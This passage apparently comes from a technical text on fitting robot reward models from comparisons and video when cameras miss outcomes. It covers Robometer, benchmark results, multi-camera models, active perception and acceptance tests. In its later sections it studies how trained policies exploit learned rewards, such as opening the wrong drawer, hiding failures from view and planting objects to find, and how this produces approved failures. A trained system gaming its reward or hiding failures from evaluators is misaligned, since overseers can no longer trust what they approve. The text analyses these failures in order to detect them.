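The second experiment tested how well the program can learn the model in five worlds with 25 hidden states. Each trial used 25,000 trajectories of 200 steps to set up the method and another 80,000 to run it. After 20 rounds, the typical error in the model had fallen to 42% of its starting value. An idealised version with practically unlimited data reached 29%. Unlabelled trajectories are easy to collect, but 105,000 is a lot for a physical robot, particularly when the starting model must already be close to the truth.

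The third experiment tested reward fitting. It skipped the belief update and distorted the averaged features directly, by amounts that correspond to average belief errors between 0.05 and 0.30. Simulated evaluators answered according to the undistorted features. The error in the weights fell as the number of comparisons grew from 10 to 50,000. For the same number of comparisons, the error was generally larger when the features were more distorted.

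The measured errors stayed below the bound throughout, but this is a weak test because the limit on the weights already keeps the error to at most about 4. With this experiment's settings and its smallest belief error, the model-error and regularisation terms of the full bound add up to about 8, even with unlimited comparisons. The bound falls below 4 only when the average belief error is about 0.01 or less, a fifth of the smallest value in the experiment.

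## Reward models trained on large collections of robot videos

Fitting a reward for one task at a time takes a lot of work, because a robot that puts away glasses, folds towels and wipes tables needs separate comparisons for each job, and perhaps a separate model of its sensors. Many researchers now train one network on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. The network takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the glass in the cupboard", and returns a score. A designer can then try it on a new task without first collecting comparisons for that task.

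These reward models usually start from a vision–language model, which has already learned from images and text to recognize objects such as cupboards. The easiest way to adapt one is to train it to predict progress through a task. Frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$, so the middle frame counts as half done. A program can compute these labels for any number of demonstrations without human help.

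Failed attempts are hard to score frame by frame. If an arm carries a glass most of the way and then drops it, progress rises and then falls, and someone would have to decide by how much at each frame. Comparing whole trajectories avoids this problem, because a successful demonstration is better than a failed attempt at the same task, regardless of how individual frames would be scored.

### How Robometer learns

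*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress labels with comparisons. Its dataset contains about 1.06 million recordings from 21 types of robot, plus some videos of people. About 140,000 of the recordings come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and simulators produced nearly three-quarters of those.

In training, the network receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames. It has three outputs, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

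$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}.$$

The progress output estimates how far the robot has got at each frame of the first video, using only that frame and earlier ones. Each estimate is a probability distribution over ten equal bins between 0 and 1. The target is a distribution over the same bins, with the true progress split between the two nearest bin centres. For example, a progress of 0.375 puts three-quarters of the weight in the bin centred on 0.35 and one-quarter in the bin centred on 0.45. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and estimated distributions.

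The success output estimates whether the task is finished at each frame. Robot operators often keep recording after they finish, which would train the network to classify finished tasks as unfinished. The researchers therefore watched ten recordings from each source and set a cut-off, typically 80–95% of the way through, after which every frame counts as finished.

The preference output gives the probability that the first video shows the better attempt. Its loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but the network processes both videos together and produces the probability directly, without the Bradley–Terry formula. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Bradley–Terry instead, with a separate score for each video, the model ranked attempts much less accurately.

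The robot's reward is the progress estimate, and training doesn't require the preferred video to have higher total progress. The comparisons affect the reward only through the network that all three outputs share. The theorem that unlimited comparisons determine every return up to a constant therefore doesn't apply, even when the cameras show everything.

### Preferences that nobody expressed

No one watched pairs of videos for this project. A program built the comparisons in three ways:

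- *Different quality.* It pairs two attempts at the same task, such as a demonstration and a failure, and prefers the better one.
- *Different tasks.* It pairs a video of one task with a video of another, picks one of the two instructions, and prefers the video that matches. The other video gets a progress label of zero throughout.
- *Rewinding.* It takes part of a successful demonstration and plays some of it backwards, so that the arm seems to undo its own work. The forward version is preferred, and the progress labels of the backward frames decrease.

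Some of the quality pairs depend on human judgement. About 12,000 recordings come from RoboArena, where people gave each attempt a partial-success score, and the program labels the higher-scored attempt in a pair as better. Those scores don't always match the same people's stated preferences. Some of the mismatches were tied scores, which produce no pair here, but others may have produced a pair that contradicts the person's preference.

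More importantly, these pairs mostly teach the network to recognise completion. If the records mark both the careful and the quick glass-carrying attempts as successes, the program never compares them. The network then learns nothing about how people trade speed against care, and a designer who wants it to learn this still has to ask people.

Constructed labels have one advantage when the view is blocked, which is that they don't depend on what an evaluator believes happened. A simulator's record of a failure stays correct even if an arm hides the falling glass. The network still has to predict that label from the video, so it can't distinguish outcomes that look identical. Some of the real-world labels are less reliable. Another vision–language model marked the successes and failures in one source of about 17,000 recordings, and the researchers discarded 45% of the original data after filtering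 it with a third model.

### Eight frames per video

Both videos have eight frames so that the network can't use length as a clue to quality, but brief events can be missed. Eight frames spread evenly over a one-minute attempt are 8.6 seconds apart, so a drawer that stays open for three seconds has only about a 35% chance of appearing in one of them.

To score a robot during an attempt, the model samples frames from the start up to the current moment, drawing a new sample for each score. A frame that shows the open drawer can therefore be in the sample at one moment and missing a few seconds later. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model's memory of key events in long or partly observed tasks. The model can still confuse two histories that differ only between the sampled frames.

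### What the comparisons added

To measure the effect of the comparisons, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without them. They tested how well each version's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

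| Training | Ranking, simulated tasks | Ranking, real robots in new scenes | Final score of successes minus failures, real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The middle row is more surprising because its comparisons come only from successful recordings, yet they raised the ranking score on real robots from 0.31 to 0.54. Rewinding seems to matter most. Removing it from the full model lowered that score to 0.48, compared with 0.56 for removing the pairs from different tasks and 0.59 for removing the quality pairs.

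On the same real-robot test, the strongest competing model, RoboReward-4B, which grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so Robometer's larger training collection accounts for much of its lead.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm using each model as the reward. Before training, the arm's existing policy took a bowl out of a dish rack in 20% of attempts. Training raised this to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. On a harder task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often gave the highest score for the wrong task. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so chance could explain part of the gap between the models on the first task but is unlikely to explain the gap on the second. These gains don't rule out the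 wrong-drawer problem that Luo and colleagues found when they trained on Robometer's scores.

### Comparing single images instead

A designer can also skip the special training and ask a general-purpose vision–language model which of two images is closer to the goal. The designer then uses the answers as comparisons to fit a small reward model for one task. RL-VLM-F works this way, and *VLM-AR3L* extends it.

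The quality of the labels depends heavily on the model that provides them. *VLM-AR3L* tested models on 100 image pairs for each of ten simulated tasks, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash was correct on 70–91% of pairs, depending on the task, while several small open models scored at or near 50% on most of the robot tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

A single image also doesn't show how the robot got there. *VLM-AR3L* gives the example of an agent that must keep moving clockwise around a ring. If each position has a fixed score, the score can't keep rising around the whole ring, because the agent returns to where it started. The method therefore trains a second network to compare the current image with one from a few steps earlier. The reward is +1 if the network detects progress with high confidence, −1 if it detects a setback with high confidence,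 and 0 otherwise. This solves the ring problem, but a reward of 0 can mean either that nothing changed or that the network's confidence was too low.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared Robometer with RL-VLM-F on pairs of complete attempts. RL-VLM-F used GPT-5 mini to compare only the last frame of each video and picked the better attempt 56% of the time. Robometer's preference output, which processes both videos, did so 83% of the time. Robometer had both more frames and special training, so the difference doesn't show how much the extra frames helped. RL-VLM-F's prompt also lets the model answer that there is no discernible difference. This test presumably counted that answer as wrong, even when the outcome wasn't visible in the last frames.

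### A test with the true state on record

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that tests such reward models on the 1,117 real-robot videos whose camera views they labelled. The videos cover 52 tasks and five types of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt.

Annotators marked when each condition of the task was met and when it stopped being met. A program turned the marks into a task-state score that can fall as well as rise. The annotators separately labelled 715 views as sufficient for judging the task, 374 as partial and 28 as insufficient. The task-state score is based on the views that show the outcome, so a book on the shelf counts as placed even for a wrist-camera video that doesn't show it.

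The study covers 27 evaluators, all of them models: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision–language models and one model that chooses among fixed answers. The main test samples one frame per second and asks whether the task state rose or fell between neighbouring frames, skipping the steps where it stayed the same. For rises and falls separately, it calculates precision, the share of a model's predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of real events that the model catches. These combine into

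$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The direction score, called Macro-F1, is the average of the $F_1$ for rises and the $F_1$ for falls.

Averaging the $F_1$ scores for rises and falls prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. About 90% of the changes are rises, so a control program that ignores the video and always answers "rising" is right about 90% of the time. Its $F_1$ is 0.948 for rises and 0 for falls, which gives a direction score of 0.474. Half of the specialised single-camera models scored below this control.

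Robometer scored 0.554. It caught 26% of the falls, and 18% of the falls it predicted were real. The best result with one camera was 0.632, from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol when it compared two neighbouring images at a time. The same model scored 0.553 when it was given the whole sequence of images. It then predicted fewer falls, and a much larger share of those predictions were correct, but it missed more of the real falls. Comparing single images can therefore help spot a sudden setback, even though it is a poor way to judge complete attempts that end out of view.

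### Good at picking attempts, poor at timing credit

The same models do much better when they only have to pick the best attempt. In the 28 tasks where attempts differed in how much the robot completed, the attempt with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When Liang, Lin and colleagues kept the top tenth of attempts by Robometer's final score, all of them were full successes, compared with 47% for a random tenth. RoboReward's top tenth was 93% full successes, although RoboReward was the worst of the specialised models at detecting falls.

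A made-up scoring rule shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model's score is 0.8 times the fraction of the video that has passed plus 0.2 times the true task state. At the end, every attempt has 0.8 from elapsed time, so the task state alone decides the ranking, and the ranking is perfect. But suppose a robot drops something 20 seconds into a 30-second attempt, which lowers the task state by 0.1. The drop takes 0.02 off the score, but the passing second adds 0.027, so the score rises and the robot gets credit for the second in which it dropped the object.

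Real models seem to rely on elapsed time less heavily. On attempts that had a setback or ended incomplete, Robometer's output correlated more with elapsed time than with the task state in 75% of cases, though the two correlations were usually close. Training on demonstrations labelled $t/T$ would encourage this. A popular test of reward models also encourages it, because the test measures how steadily the score rises during successful videos, and a clock would get a perfect result. In Robometer's own experiments, this measure was 0.93 without comparisons and 0.94 with comparisons and failed attempts, so it barely reflected the improvement found by the ranking test.

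Some setbacks also look like progress. Models were better at detecting drops than at detecting when an object was placed in the wrong container, since a wrong placement involves the same grasp, carry and release as a success. No specialised model detected more than half of the losses of progress that followed a wrong placement.

Comparisons of whole trajectories provide the kind of information that these models already use well. They show which attempt was better, but not when it became better. They also can't correct a bias towards elapsed time if the two recordings are equally long, because that bias adds the same amount to every step of both. Robometer's comparisons more than doubled its ranking score on real robots but didn't make it reliable at detecting falls. Comparisons don't appear to fix this weakness, but they don't cause it either, since RoboReward learned from grades and also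 has it.

Selection tolerates these errors because it uses only the order of the final scores. In one test, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to pick useful clips from unlabelled recordings and trained a policy to imitate them. On average, this policy succeeded 4.5 times as often as one trained on clips picked by the best alternative method. Policy training that uses the score at every step needs the score to move in the right direction at every step. A cautious designer could use the large model only to compare finished attempts, then train a smaller reward model on those comparisons, with the robot's full sensor log as input. The smaller model would still need memory, and the designer would have to decide how to divide the credit among the steps.

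### When the view hides the outcome

For 347 of the partial or insufficient videos, the benchmark also has a sufficient view of the same attempt. This allows a clean comparison, because the robot's behaviour and the true task state stay the same and only the camera changes. The direction score fell for 24 of the 26 models that could take this test:

| Model | Sufficient view | Partial or insufficient view |
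|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue-4B, which predicts the time left | 0.572 | 0.450 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole sequence | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| SOLE-R1-8B, which reasons before scoring | 0.494 | 0.498 |

A small drop doesn't necessarily mean a model handles a bad view well. The program that always outputs "rising" would show no drop, because it doesn't use the view.

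The final score can change much more than these averages suggest. In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from a wrist camera that faced the drawer front. Someone who had only the wrist camera's score would conclude that the robot had failed. This is the underestimation error that Lang and colleagues describe, except that a model makes it instead of a person. A policy trained on such scores would be rewarded for keeping its work in view of the camera.

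The 22 videos that showed no task evidence produced the opposite error. When comparing two images at a time, six of the seven general-purpose models still predicted a rise in 55–99% of the steps. When they received the whole sequence, their scores stayed nearly flat. Flat scores are more sensible here, but the benchmark counts them as wrong because the task was advancing out of view.

None of the 27 evaluators could report that the evidence was missing, partly because of how the prompts were written. They required a direction or a number, and the prompt for image pairs required a direction even when the images were ambiguous. The general-purpose models might well recognise a useless view if the prompt let them say so. The specialised models have no output for this, so a designer can't fix the problem by changing the prompt.

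Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that a model should report insufficient evidence separately from a low score, much as a human evaluator needs an "I can't tell" button. The closest existing design they identify is ProgressLM, which can output "unanswerable" when the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, but not when the camera misses the outcome. Two other models estimate their own uncertainty, but nobody has tested whether that uncertainty rises when the view gets worse. Until a model passes such a test, the designer has to check which cameras show the outcome and discard scores from those that don't.

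### What extra cameras recover

Some reward models combine images from several cameras. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on 35 million samples from real robots, simulators and videos of people. The model compares the scene before and after a short interval, using up to three camera images of each moment, and returns a number between −1 and 1 for how far the task advanced or regressed. Adding up these numbers, suitably scaled, gives the overall progress.

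On the benchmark's three-camera videos, adding the extra views raised the direction score by 0.07 to 0.10 for the four Robo-Dopamine versions and by 0.05 for SOLE-R1, which takes two cameras. All five also did better with a poor main view plus the other cameras than with a sufficient view alone, so the other cameras made up for what the main one missed. Robo-Dopamine's gain is probably overstated, because the single-camera test filled all three slots with the same image, which the model wasn't designed for and which probably lowered its single-camera score.

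How a model combines camera views matters as much as how many it has. GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two moments at a time, improved from 0.635 to 0.727 with three cameras. This was 0.048 higher than a majority vote over its answers for each camera alone, so it was combining evidence across views. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, didn't improve.

For every specialised multi-camera model tested, swapping which camera came first changed the predicted directions more often than rerunning the same input did. If an attempt's score depends strongly on camera order, that is a rough warning sign, and it is safer for a designer to treat the score as "can't tell".

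*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan et al., 2026) shows why averaging the scores from separate cameras works less well than combining the views. It adapts Robometer to four simulated tasks, including stacking one cube on another. From some angles, a cube on top of another looks much like a cube behind it, and in some recordings the arm blocks the camera's view of the stack. If one camera's score is 1.00 and a blocked camera's is 0.04, the average is 0.52, which indicates neither success nor failure. A model that processes both images together can learn to rely on the camera with the clear view.

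Their model also receives the position and direction of each camera. For every patch of an image, it calculates the line in space along which the camera sees that patch,

$$r = (d,\; c \times d),$$

where $c$ is the camera's position and $d$ the direction of the line. Two lines from different cameras that neither cross nor run parallel can't be showing the same point. The reverse doesn't hold, since lines can cross in empty space or behind the arm. Tu and colleagues state the limit plainly: geometry helps to interpret what a camera recorded but can't restore what something blocked. For that, the model needs another camera.

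In the stacking task, with camera angles similar to those in training, the average error in predicted progress was 0.140 with one camera, 0.145 when two cameras' scores were averaged, and 0.046 with the joint model. The joint model's error was 41–69% lower than that of averaging across all four tasks, and about 21% lower on real tasks with one fixed camera and one on the wrist.

Conditions in the simulated experiments were favorable. One of the two cameras always stayed in the same place, and the researchers trained a separate model for each task on several hundred attempts, with progress labels from the simulator's state. A kitchen robot would need calibrated cameras and another source of labels, which would bring back some of the per-task work that a general model was meant to remove.

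More cameras also don't help with things that aren't visible. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues list contact force and grasp stability among the things Robometer can't detect until they have a visible effect. For example, if the gripper squeezes a glass too hard, the model can't lower its score until the glass cracks.

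## Training the policy and testing the result

Whatever the evaluators and the reward model can see, the finished robot has to act on its own sensors. Its policy can depend only on the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$, which is everything it has sensed and done so far. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return under that restriction:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

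If two situations produce the same history, the robot has to treat them alike, so the best it can do is act well on average across them. A perfect reward doesn't change this, which is why the gripper behind the box needed its own memory. The robot can, however, take actions that help it tell the situations apart.

### Actions whose only use is to look

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot has to put every spoon in a kitchen on a tray. Three spoons lie on the counter, and in 40% of attempts there is a fourth in a closed drawer. The robot earns 10 for finishing, loses 4 if it leaves a spoon behind, and loses 1 if it opens the drawer to check. A robot that stops after three spoons has an expected return of 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 8.4. A robot that checks the drawer and puts any spoon it finds on the tray gets 10 − 1 = 9. Checking therefore raises the expected return by 0.6, even though the drawer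 is empty in 60% of attempts.

Suppose the reward is a progress score for each camera image, added up over the last 40 steps. With three spoons on the tray and a clear counter, the job looks 95% done, so a robot that stops there earns 40 × 0.95 = 38. If it opens a drawer and finds it empty, the score drops to 0.80 for ten steps because the arm has left the tray, and the total is 36.5. If it finds a spoon, the score instead drops to 0.75 for the 20 steps it takes to pack it, and the total is 34. Checking the drawer lowers the total in both cases, and lowers it most when there is a spoon to find, so the robot learns not to check.

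Rewarding the change in the score instead of its level reduces this problem. The drop and the recovery then cancel, except that discounting makes the later recovery count for slightly less. The robot still earns nothing for the extra spoon.

Some progress models handle such detours worse than others, depending on how they define progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a model that measures resemblance to the goal can treat a useful retreat, such as backing off to get a better grip, as a setback. A model that first writes out the remaining steps can count the retreat as progress if the plan includes it. A designer can also specify by hand which steps earn credit. *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark in which robots search, inspect and test things, gives a third of the credit for an object once the robot opens the compartment that contains it, but nothing for opening an empty compartment,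 even if it was a sensible place to look.

Comparing whole trajectories can credit the check without anyone scoring it separately. Suppose two attempts start with the same drawer contents, but only one includes a check. If the drawer contains a spoon, the return is 9 with the check and 6 without it, and at $\beta = 1$ the evaluator prefers the check 95% of the time. If the drawer is empty, the return is 9 with the check and 10 without it, and the evaluator prefers the check 27% of the time. A reward model with memory can fit these preferences by assigning a check that finds a spoon a value 3 higher than stopping, and a check that finds nothing a value 1 lower. The average difference is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is the true value of checking.

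This works only if the evaluator learns what was in the drawer even when the robot left it shut. An evaluator who assumes that a shut drawer is empty gives stopping a value of 10 and prefers it to checking 73% of the time, so somebody has to open the drawer at the end of every recording. The designer should also keep collecting comparisons during training, since a robot that earns 3 for finding a spoon might learn to put a spoon in the drawer and then find it.

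### Training with sensors the robot won't keep

During training, the robot can use extra sensors that it won't have afterwards. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use these sensors to estimate how good each action is, while the policy works from the ordinary sensors. Their method starts from a few demonstrations, which may be poor, and a rough initial policy. On eight manipulation tasks with three robots, the policies learned to gather missing information, and the method outperformed all the earlier methods the researchers tested.

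The value estimates have to be for a robot that can't see the hidden fact. A robot with a camera in the drawer would open it to fetch a spoon, but never to find out whether there is one. Value estimates for that robot would treat any action that only gathers information as wasted effort.

Another approach rewards the robot directly for gaining information. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) uses the true map of the surroundings during training to calculate rewards and detect safety violations, while the policy acts on its own observations and belief. Part of the reward is proportional to the number of map cells that change from unknown to free or occupied. This encourages the robot to look around, but it rewards mapping an irrelevant corner as much as finding the way out, so a kitchen robot with the same bonus might open every drawer in the room.

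When the robot only needs to keep known objects in view, a separate policy can move the camera. *EgoAVFlow* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026) predicts where the objects and the arm will be in the next few moments, then chooses camera positions with a clear line of sight to the important points. In tests on a real robot, this worked better than earlier methods that learned from videos of people. The method doesn't help the robot decide whether a closed drawer is worth opening.

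### Training on a fitted reward

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward to comparisons and used it to train a small four-rotor drone to fly continuous vertical loops. The evaluator compared 1.25-second clips, not whole flights. Five networks each predicted the reward at every step, and the program used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It predicted a strong preference only when the difference in predicted reward between two clips was large compared with that uncertainty. It also gave the drone extra reward for visiting states where the networks disagreed.

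In the main simulated test, a script gave 1,000 answers based on a handwritten reward. The new method reached 88.4% of the score the drone achieved when trained directly on the handwritten reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard method with the same number of answers. Each figure is the average of only three training runs, and the runs varied so much that the gap could be due to chance.

In a separate test, the researchers showed one human evaluator 1,064 pairs, discarded the "I can't tell" answers and kept the other 1,000. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, as did the policies trained on synthetic answers and on the handwritten reward. The researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human answers alone. They had no true reward for the human test, so they could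 show that the drone performed the manoeuvre but could not give it a comparable score.

The evaluator had designed the handwritten reward, yet the evaluator's preferences matched it on only 60.7% of the pairs without ties. Merk and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to write down what makes a manoeuvre look good. Some of the disagreement may instead come from what the evaluator couldn't see. The handwritten reward penalises jerky motor commands, which a video doesn't show, and drifting out of the plane of the loop, which is hard to judge from one viewpoint. The researchers note that evaluators can't see quantities such as energy use and that viewpoint affects their judgements.

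### Training directly on preferences

The alternative is to skip the reward model. In SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, the current policy produces trajectories, the program cuts them into segments, and several evaluators compare each pair. By inverting the Bradley–Terry formula, the program turns the share who prefer the first segment into the difference in return that they perceived, $D$. It then changes the policy to increase

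$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_n \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)},$$

where the product runs over the $L$ actions in the first segment of pair $n$. (The full formula also includes a factor for the other segment and limits how far the policy can move at once.) If evaluators preferred the first segment, $D$ is positive and its actions become more likely. The program uses every pair in both orders, so the actions in the other segment become less likely. For a robot with incomplete sensors, the history $h_k$ would take the place of $s_k$.

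The method assumes that evaluators judge segments by a form of bootstrapped return, which includes their estimate of how well the current policy would do from the last step onwards. Judgments of short segments depend heavily on that estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical error bound includes 96% of the evaluator's possible error in the estimate for a five-step segment and 61% for a 50-step one. Longer segments reduce the effect of this error but leave fewer pairs to compare in the same viewing time. In simulation, the best segment length increased with the viewing budget.

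Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other direct methods on three simulated robots: a four-legged walker, a two-legged runner and a swimmer. They updated each policy 100 times, with 50 simulated answers per pair. At each update, two of the other methods received 45 pairs of whole trajectories and the third received 25. SP3O received as many time steps as the 45 pairs contain, cut into segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps. At the longest task length, SP3O with at least one of these segment lengths beat all three other methods on every robot. Nothing relevant was hidden from the simulated evaluators, so the experiment doesn't test whether longer recordings reveal more.

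The main obstacle to using this method with people is the number of answers it needs. For trajectories of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, it requires 900 pairs per update, or 4.5 million answers over all of training. The drone's reward model needed 1,000 answers for 30 million simulated steps, because training can reuse a fitted reward on every new attempt. Assmus and colleagues say their method suits cases where feedback is easy to obtain. Neither study compared the two approaches on the same robot task, so it's unclear how much performance a designer gives up by fitting a reward first.

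### Why skipping the reward keeps the blind spots

Direct training removes the reward model's errors but keeps the evaluator's, because $D$ measures the difference in return that the evaluator *perceived*. In the cupboard example, the trusting evaluator's mild preference for the closed door gives a $D$ of about 0.6, although the clumsy robot has toppled the glass and the true difference is −7. The update then makes every action in the preferred recording more likely, including the one that toppled the glass.

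A fitted reward can generalize from glasses that toppled in plain view to those that toppled behind the door, if the robot's log records both. SP3O has no separate reward that could do this or that a designer could test on known failures before training starts.

### How training exploits a learned reward

A reward model can be right about most attempts and still teach the wrong behaviour. Luo and colleagues explain why their simulated arm learned to open the wrong drawer more often as it also learned to open the right one. Suppose training maximises the learned score $\hat r$ but pays a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the original policy. The best compromise is

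$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{\hat r(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace. Before training, the arm opened the right drawer in 17% of attempts and the wrong one in 14%. Robometer scored these outcomes 0.64 and 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, the formula would raise the two shares to 30% and 23% at $\lambda = 0.5$. In simulation, training raised them to about 27% and 25%.

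An ordinary accuracy check did not reveal the problem, because most failures in the check were attempts that had achieved very little and were easy to recognise. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

The same reasoning gives designers a test they can run before training. They run the initial policy a few hundred times, label the true outcomes, and check whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. Luo and colleagues applied the test to an arm that had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. They predicted that training would exploit Robometer in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The test was right in all nine experiments, and in seven of them they made the prediction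 before training.

They also found a fix for robots that train in simulation. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the scene again and scores the new images. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it. On the real robot, policies trained this way failed by opening the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original scores. The two sets of policies had similar success rates.

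Part of the cause is that reward models get too few examples of failure. Tian and colleagues compared three models' rewards with people's scores of real robot attempts. The models ranked pairs of attempts correctly 72–77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools (guessing gives 50%). In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models gave it high rewards. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped one of the models. Videos of failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores to the videos improved it by about 10% on the hardest tasks.

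Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested whether such data also improves the trained robot. They trained a real arm on three tasks using Robometer's scores and a human label for success, then ran 20 blind trials per task and condition. The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% after they adapted it using failures. Even failures acted out by a person's hands or generated in a simulator helped. On cup stacking, training with the original model reduced success from 45% to 5%. That model gave a score of around 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked.

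More failure data didn't always help. A reward model's score on recorded videos correlated only weakly with the robot's performance after training (0.40 over 15 cases, which could be chance), so a designer has to test the trained robot as well as the reward.

Tian and colleagues answer the objection that these models mainly lack information, such as touch, force and sound, by pointing out that people judged the same attempts accurately without those signals. This is convincing when a lid visibly hits a bowl, but not when a glass is hidden behind a cupboard door, because people would misjudge that attempt too. If the attempt failed, its recording would enter the training data as a success unless somebody had looked inside the cupboard.

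### An acceptance test with a withheld view

The final test needs a source of truth that the evaluators, the reward model and the policy have never used. For the cupboard, this could be a camera inside it, or a person who opens the door after each run. The designer runs the policies from before and after training 100 times each, from matched starting situations. Evaluators then approve or reject the ordinary recordings in shuffled order, without knowing which policy produced them. Suppose the results are as follows:

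| Out of 100 runs | Before training | After training | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by evaluators | 60 | 90 | +30 (19 to 41) |
| Successful according to the withheld view | 58 | 70 | +12 (−1 to 25) |
| Approved, but failed | 4 | 21 | +17 (8 to 26) |
| Rejected, but successful | 2 | 1 | −1 (−4 to 2) |

The intervals treat the runs as independent. For approved failures, the calculation is

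$$0.17 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{100} + \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{100}} = 0.17 \pm 0.09.$$

Chance could explain the rise in success but not the rise in approved failures. Approvals exceeded successes by 2 runs before training and by 20 afterwards. The share of approved runs that were failures rose from 7% to 23%. These intervals don't cover the variation between training runs, so the designer should repeat the training before concluding that the problem lies in the method and not just in this policy.

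The evaluators approved 4 of the 42 failures before training and 21 of the 30 afterwards. They judged both sets together, so a general loss of strictness can't explain the difference. The trained robot's failures are harder to recognise. Relative to the initial policy, this is deceptive inflation, because both approval and overestimation have increased.

The trained robot fails less often, but people catch fewer of its failures, so whether it is still an improvement depends on how much harm a missed failure does. If a missed failure does three times as much harm as one that somebody notices and fixes, the total harm rises from 38 + 3 × 4 = 50 to 9 + 3 × 21 = 72. The designer should set a limit on approved failures before seeing the results. Even zero approved failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

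To find the cause, the designer can show the evaluators the 21 approved failures again with the withheld view, and check what the learned reward gave each one. Different patterns point to different steps:

| What the designer finds | Step to revisit |
|---|---|
| Evaluators reject the runs once they see inside the cupboard | Collecting comparisons: add a view, or record until the result is visible |
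| The original recording showed the fault, but evaluators missed it | Collecting comparisons: slow the playback around contact, or train the evaluators |
| Evaluators reject successful work they can't see, and the robot wastes effort on displaying it | Modelling beliefs: measure how often they suspect a hidden failure, and show them real outcomes |
| Evaluators reject the runs, but the learned reward is high | Fitting the reward: add failures, missing sensor readings or memory |
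| The learned reward is low for failures, but the robot keeps failing | Training the policy: add memory, or more practice on those situations |
| The robot never looks before acting, although looking would help | Choosing what to compare: use whole attempts instead of short segments or single frames |

If the designer then adds the cupboard camera's footage to the training data, that camera can no longer provide the withheld view. A robot trained with this footage might learn to topple glasses behind a tall jug, where the camera can't see them, so someone has to move the jug for the next test.
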